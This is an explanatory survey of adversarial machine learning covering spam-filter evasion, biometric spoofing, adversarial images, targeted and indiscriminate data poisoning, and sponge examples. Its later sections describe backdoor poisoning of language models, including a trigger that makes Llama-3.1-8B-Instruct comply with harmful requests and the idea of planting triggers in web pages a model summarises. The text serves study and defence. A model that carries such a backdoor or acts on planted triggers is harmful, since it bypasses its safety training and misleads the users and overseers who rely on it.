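Without an attack, the eight filters did about equally well. All of them got worse as the number of changed words rose, and by 30 to 50 changes per message, depending on the filter, they caught no spam. This was true at every setting the researchers considered, so lowering the threshold a little wouldn't have helped. To catch any of the altered spam, the defender would have had to block more than a tenth of the real mail.

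The filters failed at very different rates as the attack got stronger, though. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly better than the others at every strength of attack, but a designer who had compared only ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to choose it. It probably did better because its weights were spread more evenly over many words. In the five-word example, if each useful change lowered the score by only 0.1, the spammer would need 33 changes instead of two. Biggio and Roli describe several defences from before 2010 that trained filters to rely a little on many words rather than heavily on a few.

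The experiment is a worst case for the filter in several ways. The filter never retrains, and the spammer knows all its weights, which a real spammer would have to work out from queries. The researchers also altered the list of words that represents each message rather than the message itself. Adding 40 innocent words at the bottom of an advertisement is easy, but misspelling 40 of its own words could make it unreadable.

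Ordinary accuracy was also a poor guide to security in an experiment with a training-time attack. Biggio and colleagues simulated a network intrusion detector that learns what normal traffic looks like by counting how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a packet. The attacker takes the packets of a planned intrusion, shuffles their bytes so that they no longer do anything, and sends them while the detector is collecting its training data. The shuffled packets have the same byte counts as the real intrusion, so the detector learns to treat the intrusion as normal. Of two versions of the detector, the one that fitted its training data very closely performed slightly better without an attack, but it fell behind once about 1% of the training packets came from the attacker. The other version's performance hardly changed until that share passed 30%.

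### Impersonating one enrolled user

The biometric system in the targeted experiment stores a fingerprint and a face for each enrolled user. Someone who wants to get in claims to be a certain user and presents a finger and a face. One program compares the finger with the stored print and returns a score $s_1$, and another does the same for the face and returns $s_2$. The system then asks how much more likely these scores would be from the real user than from an impostor, and accepts the claim if

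$$\frac{p(s_1 \mid \text{genuine})}{p(s_1 \mid \text{impostor})} \times \frac{p(s_2 \mid \text{genuine})}{p(s_2 \mid \text{impostor})} \ge t.$$

Many people believed such a combination was hard to fool because an impostor would have to fake both traits. Biggio and colleagues tested this with an impostor who faked only one. The impostor knows whom to impersonate and which traits the system checks, but knows nothing about the formula or the threshold $t$ and gets no feedback.

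They used a public set of scores from the US standards institute NIST, covering 517 people. Each person has one genuine score per trait, from a comparison with their own stored data, and 516 impostor scores, from comparisons with everyone else's. That makes 517 genuine pairs of scores and 266,772 impostor pairs. The researchers fitted the formula on 80% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. To simulate a fake fingerprint, they replaced the fingerprint score in an impostor's pair with one that a genuine user had received. They therefore assumed that the fake matches the stored print exactly as well as the real finger does.

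At a setting that admits 90% of genuine users, the system normally accepts one impostor in a thousand. It accepts an impostor with a perfect copy of the user's face 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint about 70% of the time. In the terms used for spam filters, these false acceptances are false negatives. Genuine users notice no change, because the system still admits 90% of them.

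Copying one trait can be enough because the formula multiplies the evidence from both. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the threshold is 100 and the impostor's own face makes the claim 20 times less likely to be genuine. If a copied fingerprint makes it 10,000 times more likely, the product is 500 and the system accepts the claim. A copied face might make the claim only 200 times more likely, and if the impostor's own finger makes it 50 times less likely, the product is 4 and the system rejects it. The results suggest that the fingerprint program was better at telling people apart than the face program. If so, the system was right to give fingerprints more weight against ordinary impostors, but that weight also made a copied fingerprint more useful to an attacker. The formula had been fitted only to impostors who present their own finger and face, and they hardly ever produce an excellent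 fingerprint match together with a very poor face match.

Biggio and colleagues concede that perfect fakes may be too pessimistic an assumption, though Biggio and Roli note that Matsumoto and others had fooled recognition systems with fingerprints made of plastic-like material even before the first work on spam filters in 2004. The 70% is also based on the genuine scores of only about 100 people, a fifth of the 517, so it could easily be off by several percentage points. It is also an average over many possible victims, so a copy of one particular person's fingerprint may work nearly always or only seldom, depending on how well that person's finger matches.

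### From word weights to images

An attacker can see from a linear filter's weights which words to change. A nonlinear classifier has no fixed list of useful changes, because the effect of one change depends on the others, and for some years this looked like protection. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tried to evade their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive strategy worked for only 0.025% of the files, and they suspected that the detector was robust because it was nonlinear.

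The weakness was in the attack. The Cagliari group realised that an attacker can use the gradient of the classifier's score in place of the weights. The gradient is a list of how fast the score would change if each feature of the input changed slightly. For a linear filter it is just the list of weights, and for a nonlinear classifier the attacker can recompute it after every small step. In the same year the group used this method to evade nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used it too and showed that they had been wrong about PDF detectors.

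Szegedy and others found much the same thing in image classifiers while trying to learn what a neural network bases its labels on. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. The changes they found were almost invisible, although they had expected the background or the shape of the object to change. Researchers call such altered inputs *adversarial examples*, and after 2014 the subject drew great interest from people who had never worked on spam.

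The simplest way to make an adversarial image takes one step. Let $\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)$ be the loss, a number that is large when the network $f$ gives the label $y$ little probability for image $x$. To get the image away from its correct label $y$, the attacker raises the loss for $y$ by moving every pixel value a small amount $\varepsilon$ up or down, according to the sign of the gradient:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big).$$

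To get one particular wrong label $t$, the attacker lowers the loss for $t$ instead:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), t)\big).$$

Most later methods repeat this in smaller steps.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

Researchers who study image classifiers call the attack in the second formula "targeted". In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) call an adversarial image targeted if the attacker chose its wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label would do. The definition does not depend on how many images the attacker cares about.

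This use of the word probably came from the kind of problem researchers were studying. Someone attacking an image classifier usually worked on one picture at a time, so there was little reason to ask which inputs the attacker was after. But with 1,000 possible labels, it was natural to ask which wrong one the attacker wanted. In spam filtering, by contrast, there were thousands of messages to choose from and only one possible wrong label for each.

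The two meanings of "targeted" came into conflict when Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, extended the older framework to classifiers with more than two classes. They kept "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the choice of inputs or victims, and introduced *error specificity* for the choice of label. An attack is error-specific if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and error-generic if any wrong label will do. Biggio and Roli adopted the same terms, and both papers explain in a footnote that they reject using "targeted" for the choice of label because it can cause confusion. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, still define a targeted attack as one that aims for a predetermined category.

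The attacker can make either choice independently of the other, which gives four combinations. The examples here are invented.

| | Any wrong label will do (error-generic) | One particular wrong label (error-specific) |
|---|---|---|
| **One chosen input or victim (targeted)** | A fugitive alters one passport photo so that a border system doesn't recognise it as theirs | A burglar alters one photo so that a door camera takes it for the owner of the house |
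| **Any of a wide class (indiscriminate)** | A vandal adds a pattern to every photo on a website so that its automatic captions are wrong | A shop adds a pattern to all its product photos so that an image search labels them as a famous brand |

Biggio and Roli write the two kinds of error as two objective functions. Let $f_l(x)$ be the classifier's score for label $l$. An error-generic attacker wants some wrong label to beat the correct label $k$ by as much as possible:

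$$\text{maximise}_{x'} \;\; \max_{l \ne k} f_l(x') - f_k(x').$$

An error-specific attacker wants the chosen label $t$ to beat all the others:

$$\text{maximise}_{x'} \;\; f_t(x') - \max_{l \ne t} f_l(x').$$

In both cases the altered image must stay within a set distance of the original. If there are only two labels, the formulas are identical, because $t$ is the only wrong label and $k$ is the only label it has to outscore. Spam filtering has only two labels, so the distinction wasn't needed there.

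With three or more labels, causing any error is a different aim from causing a particular one. Biggio and Roli report an attack on the vision system of a robot that recognises 28 kinds of object, in which the attacker alters a picture of a laundry detergent so that the system labels it a cup. Suppose the picture scores 5.0 for detergent, 4.5 for hair spray and 2.0 for cup, and a slight change makes these 4.4, 4.6 and 2.1. An error-generic attacker, who wants any wrong label, has succeeded because hair spray now leads by 0.2, but an attacker who wants the label "cup" is still 2.5 points short. The real experiment also tested a defence that rejects any picture too unlike the training examples. It helped only against small changes, because larger ones made the network's internal description of the detergent indistinguishable from that of a cup, although the picture still looked nothing like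 one.

Impersonation can be targeted in both senses, which may have added to the confusion. In the experiment with faces and fingerprints, the system only accepts or rejects a claimed identity, so an impostor can cause only one kind of error, and the attack is targeted because it concerns one user's account. If the system instead had to identify which of its 517 users was present, the same impostor would want the system to label the impostor's face as the victim, which is one particular wrong label out of hundreds.

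### Why a particular wrong label is harder to get

An image that gets the chosen wrong label has also got a wrong label, so an error-specific attack can never be easier than an error-generic one. Let $D_t(x)$ be the smallest change that gives image $x$ the label $t$. The smallest change that gives it any wrong label is

$$D(x) = \min_{t \ne y} D_t(x).$$

An error-generic attacker accepts any wrong label, so the attacker only has to change the input enough to reach the nearest one. A classifier with 1,000 labels has 999 wrong labels for each input, at different distances, instead of the single one that a two-label classifier has.

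Carlini and Wagner measured how much these distances differ. They assumed an attacker with full access to the network and searched for the smallest change that would produce a given label. For each set of images, they reported three results: the best case, where the attacker takes whichever wrong label is easiest to produce; the average case, where the wrong label is picked at random; and the worst case, where the attacker needs the hardest label. The table gives the average straight-line distance between the original and changed images, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

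| Images | Labels | Easiest wrong label | Random wrong label | Hardest wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet (larger photos) | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The rows aren't comparable with each other because the image sizes and networks differ. The hardest label takes about twice as large a change as the easiest for digits, three times as large for the small photos and seven times as large for ImageNet. The researchers tried only 100 randomly chosen labels per image on ImageNet to find the best and worst cases, so the real gap there is probably wider. The gap for the small photos is somewhat exaggerated because the network already got about 20% of them wrong, and those need no change in the best case.

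The difference is more striking when measured by the number of pixels altered. On ImageNet, the attacker had to alter an average of 48 pixels for the easiest label, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest, out of about 89,000 in the image. The attack succeeded for every image and every label tried, so a "harder" label was only one that required more changes.

Whether a weaker attack works at all depends on whether the attacker needs a particular wrong label or will accept any. Carlini and Wagner also tested the one-step method with the best step size for each image. On ImageNet, it always produced some wrong label, but it produced a randomly chosen one only 2% of the time and the hardest one never. With ten labels, it produced the randomly chosen one 42% of the time for digits and 51% for small photos. Repeating the step in small increments raised the ImageNet rate for a randomly chosen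 label from 2% to 99%, so an attacker with full access could overcome the problem even in 2016.

Some wrong labels are much easier to reach than others, and an error-generic attacker, who accepts any wrong label, ends up at those without aiming for them. *Almost for Free* (2026) reports which wrong labels images received after the attacker altered them with a simple image filter. If the 1,000 ImageNet labels were equally likely, each would receive 0.1% of the successful attacks. With the fainter of two alterations, 39.1% ended up as "window screen", and "spider web" and "harp" were also in the top five. All three objects are made of fine lines, and the filter may leave a similar texture. With the stronger alteration, the most common label was "swing", at 20.1%. Many labels never came up, and an attacker who wanted one of those would have had to try much harder.

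Biggio and Roli object to judging security by the smallest successful change, since a real attacker has no reason to stop at the first change that barely works. They prefer to fix the amount of change allowed and measure how often the attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues did this for more than a hundred attacks in which the attacker can't see the victim's network or send it queries. The attacker instead makes the adversarial images on their own network, called a surrogate, and hopes the images also fool the victim's network. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

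The test used 1,000 images in the style of ImageNet, and the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers altered the images using one network, the surrogate, and tried them on 13 classifiers, including the surrogate and five with defences. The table shows five methods tested for both kinds of error. Each method varies the images or the surrogate at each step so that the attack doesn't depend on the quirks of one network.

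| Method | Any wrong label | One chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 91.2% | 37.7% |
| L2T | 76.4% | 56.6% |
| DeCoWA | 74.4% | 23.8% |
| BSR | 74.0% | 23.6% |
| STM | 73.0% | 17.6% |

Every method found it harder to produce the chosen label than any wrong label, even though the attacker could take 300 steps for the chosen label and only 10 for any wrong one. Three methods nearly match L2T in the first column but do much worse than it in the second, so success at causing errors in general is a poor predictor of success at causing a particular one.

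For L2T, about four fifths of the difference comes from the defended classifiers. On the eight ordinary ones, it caused any wrong label 87% of the time on average and a chosen one 80% of the time. On the five defended ones, the averages were 59% and 19%, and on four of those five it caused the chosen label less than 3% of the time. OPS got its chosen label between 36% and 70% of the time on the same five, so L2T's low rates don't show that these defences stop targeted attacks in general.

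The error-generic figures also slightly overstate the attacker's success, because Wang and colleagues count every mislabelled image, including any that the classifier would have got wrong without the attack. On a classifier trained on adversarial images as a defence, even the weakest attacks scored about 40%, which suggests that most of those errors had nothing to do with the attack. The error-specific figures don't have this problem, because a chosen label rarely comes up by accident when there are 1,000 possible labels.

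### One change that works on most images

All these attackers compute a new change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern $v$ that an attacker could add to any image to change its label. This is about as indiscriminate as an integrity violation can get, since the attacker doesn't need to know what the images show.

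Such a change is easy to find for a linear spam filter. Adding "meeting" and "attached" lowers the score of every message that lacks them by the same 3.3 points. It's much less obvious that a single change should work against a neural network across thousands of different pictures.

The researchers built the pattern by adding it to each of a set of sample images in turn. If an image's label didn't change, they computed the smallest extra change that would give the image another label, and added that to the pattern. Whenever the pattern exceeded the permitted size, they scaled or trimmed it back. They kept going through the images until the pattern changed the label of a large enough share of them.

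A pattern made from 10,000 sample images, which changed each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network, with six tested. A pattern made from only 500 sample images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 labels, still changed the labels of more than 30% of the new images on one of the networks. The patterns also worked on networks they weren't made for. One made for VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on each of the other five.

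These percentages count every changed label as a success for the attacker, even if the network had misclassified the picture and the pattern happened to correct it. This can't make much difference with networks that classify most pictures correctly without the pattern.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried to defend a network by training it further on images with such patterns added. A new pattern made for the retrained network still changed 76% of the labels, down from 94%.

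The classifier tended to assign the altered images to a few labels, which the researchers call dominant. They suggest that these labels take up large regions of the space of possible images, so changing an image in almost any direction is likely to move it into one of those regions. The attacker didn't choose these labels and couldn't predict them, so the attack is indiscriminate and error-generic, like the vandal's in the table of four combinations.

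The shop's attack in that table, in which every picture gets the same chosen label, ought to be much harder, because one pattern has to work on thousands of different images. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, did this without access to the victim's network or its training data. Their surrogate is CLIP, a public model that turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. The attacker types in the names of the wanted label and the other labels. The program then adjusts the pattern until adding it to a picture changes the picture's list in the same direction as replacing the picture's own label with the wanted one changes the phrase's list. It also shifts, turns and resizes the images while doing this, so that the pattern doesn't work only in one exact position.

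On ImageNet, a single pattern made classifiers assign the attacker's chosen label to up to 85% of the images. Success rates reached 84% on commercial image search engines, including Google's and Baidu's, and 80% on the chatbots GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. These are the best results from tests on many systems, so the attack would typically succeed less often. A shop that wants its goods to appear in searches for a famous brand can still benefit from a pattern that works on only half its photos.

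## Poisoning a neural network: every input, one input, or inputs with a trigger

Someone who can slip a few images into a neural network's training data might want the network to get worse at everything, to mislabel one particular picture, or to mislabel any picture that carries a certain mark. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls these indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning, and illustrates them with a network that reads street signs. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the network mistake stop signs in general for speed limits. Targeted poisoning makes it misread one particular stop sign while reading the rest correctly. A backdoor makes it misread any stop sign that carries the attacker's mark, called a trigger, such as a small sticker.

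In each case, the attacker controls a small share of the training data. A backdoor also requires someone to add the trigger to the inputs the network later receives.

### Optimising over a training run

Let $D$ be the clean training data and $P$ the examples that the attacker adds. The network trains on both and ends up with the weights

$$\theta^*(P) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(D \cup P,\, \theta),$$

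where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. Let $L(V, \theta)$ be the network's loss on a set $V$ of ordinary images with their correct labels. The indiscriminate attacker wants to

$$\text{maximise}_{P}\;\; L\big(V, \theta^*(P)\big).$$

The targeted attacker has a set $T$ of chosen images, often just one, and gives each the wrong label that the network should learn. The goal is then to

$$\text{minimise}_{P}\;\; L\big(V, \theta^*(P)\big) + L\big(T, \theta^*(P)\big).$$

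The first term keeps the network accurate on all other inputs, so that nobody suspects an attack. The formula for a backdoor is the same, except that $T$ contains various images with the trigger added.

The indiscriminate attacker has the hardest job in one respect. Cinà and colleagues point out that training lowers the network's error on the same kind of data where this attacker wants to raise it. The other two attackers, like the network's owner, want it to do well on ordinary images.

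All three have to predict the outcome of a training run. To improve a poisoned image step by step, the attacker needs to know how changing it would affect the final loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial P}.$$

The first factor is an ordinary gradient. The second describes how every trained weight would shift if the attacker changed one pixel of one poisoned image, and computing it exactly for a large network would take too long to be practical. Muñoz-González and colleagues approximated it in 2017 by tracing the training steps backwards. Lu, Kamath and Yu ran that method on the full MNIST set of handwritten digits in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022). The attack took 2,153 hours, about three months, and lowered the accuracy of a small image network by 0.09 percentage points.

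The attacker may also be a company that the victim hired to train the network. Indiscriminate poisoning is then useless, because the victim will measure the accuracy and reject the network. A network with a backdoor passes that check. A network might also pass it after what Cinà and colleagues call sponge poisoning, which makes a network slower instead of less accurate.

### The limit of Kearns and Li

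Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit that applies to any learning algorithm, however much data and computing power it has. An attacker who controls a share of at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

of the training examples can prevent the algorithm from reliably getting its error below $\varepsilon$. For an error of 5%, that share is $0.05/1.05$, or about 4.8%.

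A simplified version of the argument shows where the formula comes from. A spam filter learns from 1,000 correctly labelled messages, 50 of which come from a certain mailing list. It must choose between two rules that differ only in whether they treat the list's messages as spam or as legitimate. The attacker adds 50 more messages from the list with the wrong label. The training data now contains 50 list messages marked as spam and 50 marked as legitimate, and it would be the same whichever rule was true. The filter therefore has no basis for choosing between the rules, and if it picks the wrong one it will mislabel 5% of future mail. The attacker's 50 messages make up 4.8% of the 1,050 training messages.

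An attacker who controls a share $\beta$ of the data can force an error of $\beta/(1-\beta)$, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

The limit assumes that the classifier always gives the same input the same label. A filter that labelled each list message at random, with equal odds, would get half of them wrong whichever rule was true, giving an error of 2.5%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that a randomised classifier can approach half the old limit in general with a reasonable amount of data, which settled a question open since 1999.

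Barreno and colleagues note that the limit covers integrity and availability attacks, targeted or not. It concerns the number of wrong labels, regardless of the attacker's aim. It also describes a worst case, which assumes that the data contain an ambiguous group of just the right size and that the attacker knows about it. Cruder attacks do far less damage. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled digits to MNIST as there were correct ones, the accuracy of their two neural networks fell by only 0.1 and 0.07 points, although by the formula an attacker with half the data could prevent learning altogether.

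### Lowering accuracy on every image

Lu and colleagues then built a much stronger indiscriminate attack. They trained a second network to alter copies of training images so that a classifier trained on them would do worse on new images. The altered images keep their correct labels, and those made to attack neural networks look very similar to the originals. The attacker adds three altered images for every 100 clean ones. The table compares the damage they do with the damage done by the same number of mislabelled images. ResNet-18 is a widely used image network.

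| Classifier and images | Accuracy without poison | Points lost to mislabelled images | Points lost to the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| Small image network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| Small image network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

The error rate of ResNet-18 roughly doubles, from 5% to 10.6%, though most users would still find the classifier usable. Preparing the poison took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. The loss of 5.54 points is more than the 3% that Kearns and Li's formula gives for this ratio of poisoned to clean images, because the formula is for the best possible learner and ResNet-18 was not designed to resist poison.

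This attacker knows the training data, the type of network and the training procedure. Results vary when the attacker knows less. Poison made against a simple three-layer network lowered the small image network's accuracy on MNIST by 0.62 points instead of 1.11. The defences tested didn't help much. The best one removes the 3% of training images with the most unusual effect on the network, and it only reduced the drop from 1.11 points to 0.98.

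Lu and colleagues also found that two older attacks on a simpler classifier became less effective as the training set grew, even with the poison fixed at 3% of the data. This casts doubt on earlier results from sets of 1,000 images or fewer. Cinà and colleagues considered it an open question whether indiscriminate poisoning can seriously damage deep networks in practice. Some attacks had done so, but they relied on altering a large part of the training data, which few attackers can do.

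### Changing the label of one image

Targeted poisoning of neural networks made quicker progress. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that a single poisoned image can be enough for such an attack. Their attack is "clean-label": the poisoned image looks normal and has the correct label, so a person checking the training data will find nothing wrong.

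It works best when the victim takes a network that someone else has trained and retrains only its last layer. The earlier layers stay fixed and turn each picture $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, the network's internal description. Suppose the attacker wants a certain photo $z$ of a dog labelled as a fish. The attacker takes a photo $x$ of a fish and looks for a faint change $\delta$ that brings its description as close as possible to that of the dog:

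$$\text{minimise}_{\delta}\;\; \lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(z)\rVert^2, \quad \text{with } \delta \text{ small}.$$

The altered photo still looks like a fish, so whoever labels it will correctly call it one. The last layer then learns to label this description "fish". The dog photo, which the attacker never alters, has nearly the same description, so it gets the same label.

If the victim retrains the whole network, the descriptions of the two photos change during training and can become less similar. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images to make the attack reliable in that case, and they assumed that the attacker knew the victim's network completely. Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, removed that assumption. They used several poisoned images whose descriptions surround the target's, and computed them on several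 networks at once so that the attack would also work on an unknown one. They also point out that the victim can't detect such an attack from the network's overall accuracy. RONI missed most focused attacks on SpamBayes for the same reason.

Networks trained from scratch were harder to poison. Muñoz-González and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that neural networks were more resilient than other classifiers. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first clean-label attack to succeed against networks trained from scratch. The attack simulates a few steps of training instead of the whole run, and repeats this on many networks at different stages of training.

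*Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al., 2020) introduced a method that needs less computation and works on the full-sized ImageNet collection. It alters the poisoned images so that learning their correct labels moves the network's weights in the direction that would make it give the target the wrong label. Every training step on these images therefore also brings the network closer to mislabeling the target. The attack changes only a small fraction of the training images.

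### Does one target need less poison?

The figures of about 50 images for one target and about a thousand for the 5.54-point loss on CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different networks and attackers with different knowledge. They also measured success differently, since an attack on one image either works or fails, whereas an indiscriminate attack can succeed to varying degrees.

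Counting poisoned images per error can even reverse the ranking of the two attacks. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a loss of 5.54 points means 554 more errors, or about two poisoned images per error. The targeted attack needs about 50 for its single error, 25 times as many, and the gap would be wider with a larger test set. But the indiscriminate attack is of little use to an attacker who cares about one particular photo, because a drop of that size gives only about a 6% chance that this photo is among the new errors.

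Lu and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they used *MetaPoison* for the indiscriminate goal. With 3% poison, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 2.05 points, so a method that works well on one target doesn't necessarily do much general damage. They didn't measure how much poison *MetaPoison* needs for a single target on the same network.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can replace a share $\eta$ of the training examples after finding out which input the classifier will have to label. They proved that this attacker can force an error proportional to $d\eta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules the learner can choose from can label in every possible combination. An attacker who doesn't know the input can only force an error proportional to $\eta$.

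Suppose a filter learns from 1,000 messages, 50 from each of 20 senders, and has to work out separately whether each sender is a spammer, so that $d = 20$. An attacker replaces 25 of one sender's messages with copies that have the wrong label. That is 2.5% of the data, and the filter can now only guess about that sender, which affects one future message in 20. An attacker who wanted errors in general would have to replace 500 messages, half the data, to have the same effect on every sender. The 25 messages are enough if the attacker wanted to block one known sender.

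Targeted poisoning therefore needs less data, but mainly because the attacker is trying to achieve less. The same 25 messages do the same harm in both cases. The targeted attacker has the advantage of choosing them after learning which sender matters.

The advantage can be greater when the clean data are noisy. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) that the extra error then grows with $\sqrt{d\eta}$ instead of $d\eta$. With $d = 20$ and one example in a thousand poisoned, that is 14% instead of 2%, ignoring constants. If about half of a sender's mail is spam, changing a few labels is enough to change which label is more common.

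These results are little help in estimating how much poisoned data a particular neural network can tolerate. A large network can fit a very large number of arbitrary labels, so its $d$ is also very large and the formula gives no useful guarantee.

### Inputs with a trigger

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so they aren't classifiers. The researchers trained 72 of them from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attacker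 wanted the model to produce nonsense whenever the trigger appeared and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text, and the successful attacks caused increases of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model.

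Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker could control about 0.27% of a typical training collection by tampering with Wikipedia, so an attacker could easily insert 250 documents.

The sender example suggests why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. The trigger is like a 21st sender who never appears in the clean data. No clean mail from that sender contradicts the poison, and adding more from the other 20 doesn't weaken the attack. Words that were rare or absent in SpamBayes's training data were easy to poison for the same reason. Souly and colleagues mention that larger models learn more from each example, which is another likely reason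 the number matters more.

Kearns and Li's limit still holds, because it concerns errors on ordinary inputs, and the poisoning adds hardly any of those. Hanneke and colleagues describe an earlier proof that a learner can withstand targeted poisoning if the poisoned share of the data shrinks towards zero as the data grow. A constant 250 documents meets that condition, but the proof covers only inputs from the same source as the clean data, which excludes prompts with the trigger.

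This backdoor is hard to classify by its goal. Cinà and colleagues count backdoors as integrity violations, because the model otherwise works normally and the attacker gets a wrong output on demand. But nonsense is useless to the person who receives it, so the harm looks more like a loss of availability. An attacker who types the trigger into their own prompt only spoils their own answer. To deny service to other users, the attacker would have to get the trigger into text those users give the model, such as a web page they ask it to summarise.

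Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that is more clearly an integrity violation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that refuses harmful requests, on examples in which it complied with harmful requests that ended with a trigger. Refusing harmful requests is much like filtering, and a harmful request that gets through is a false negative. Again the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

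There is less evidence for classification itself. Souly and colleagues report that Wan and others (2023) needed only 100 poisoned examples to make T5, a language model, treat a phrase the attacker chose as negative, the kind of judgement a sentiment classifier makes. But Wan and others didn't vary the amount of clean data, so we can't tell from their result whether 100 would still be enough with a hundred times as much clean data.

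It is also unclear how long these backdoors last. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the safety training that companies give a model before releasing it.

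## Denying service without touching the training data

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes worked only if the filter learned from the attacker's mail. An attacker who can't influence training can still attack availability at test time, but Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that such attacks on learning components were "not common". They suspected that attackers had easier ways to deny service, such as flooding a server with ordinary traffic. Early learned filters may also have been hard to overload, since adding up word weights takes hardly any computing power.

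They did imagine two such attacks. In one, the attacker sends intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate computer, so that an intrusion prevention system blocks that computer. In the other, the attacker sends many images to a spam filter that analyses them, which takes much longer than checking text, so the mail piles up. Researchers have since tested attacks similar to both. Some exhaust the machine that runs the model, and others make a content filter reject its own users' harmless requests.

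### Inputs that cost too much

A neural network can need very different amounts of computation for two inputs of the same length. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs that make a network use as much energy and time as possible. They give two reasons for the variation.

Language models process text as tokens, and unusual words need more tokens than common ones. The 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" splits into four tokens. With a single typo it splits into seven, and a 16-character string of eight letters, each followed by a slash, splits into 16. A translation model also writes its output one token at a time and runs the network again for each token, so an input that leads to a long translation takes even more computation. If the input and the output both take four times as many tokens, the computation can grow roughly sixteenfold.

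The other reason is that some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Many networks set negative intermediate values to zero, so an input that produces fewer negative values makes those chips use more energy.

The researchers considered three attackers: one who knows the whole network, one who can only send queries and measure the time or energy they take, and one who can't measure anything and has to reuse sponge examples made for another model. The first two can use the same search. They start with a pool of random inputs, keep the tenth that take the most time or energy, combine and alter these to make new ones, and repeat. The table shows results for the attacker who knows the network, as multiples of the time or energy that ordinary text of the same length takes on a graphics processor.

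| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | 1.9× | 2.2× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| Translating English to French | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
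| Translating English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| Translating English to Russian | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

The first two tasks are ordinary classification, and the attack only doubles their energy use and hardly affects the delay. Translation is affected most because the attacker can also lengthen the output. The pronoun task ends in a simple decision like the first two, but it can take up to 27 times as much energy, so a classifier isn't safe just because its answer is short. Random text also takes a lot of energy to process, and an attacker can produce it without any search.

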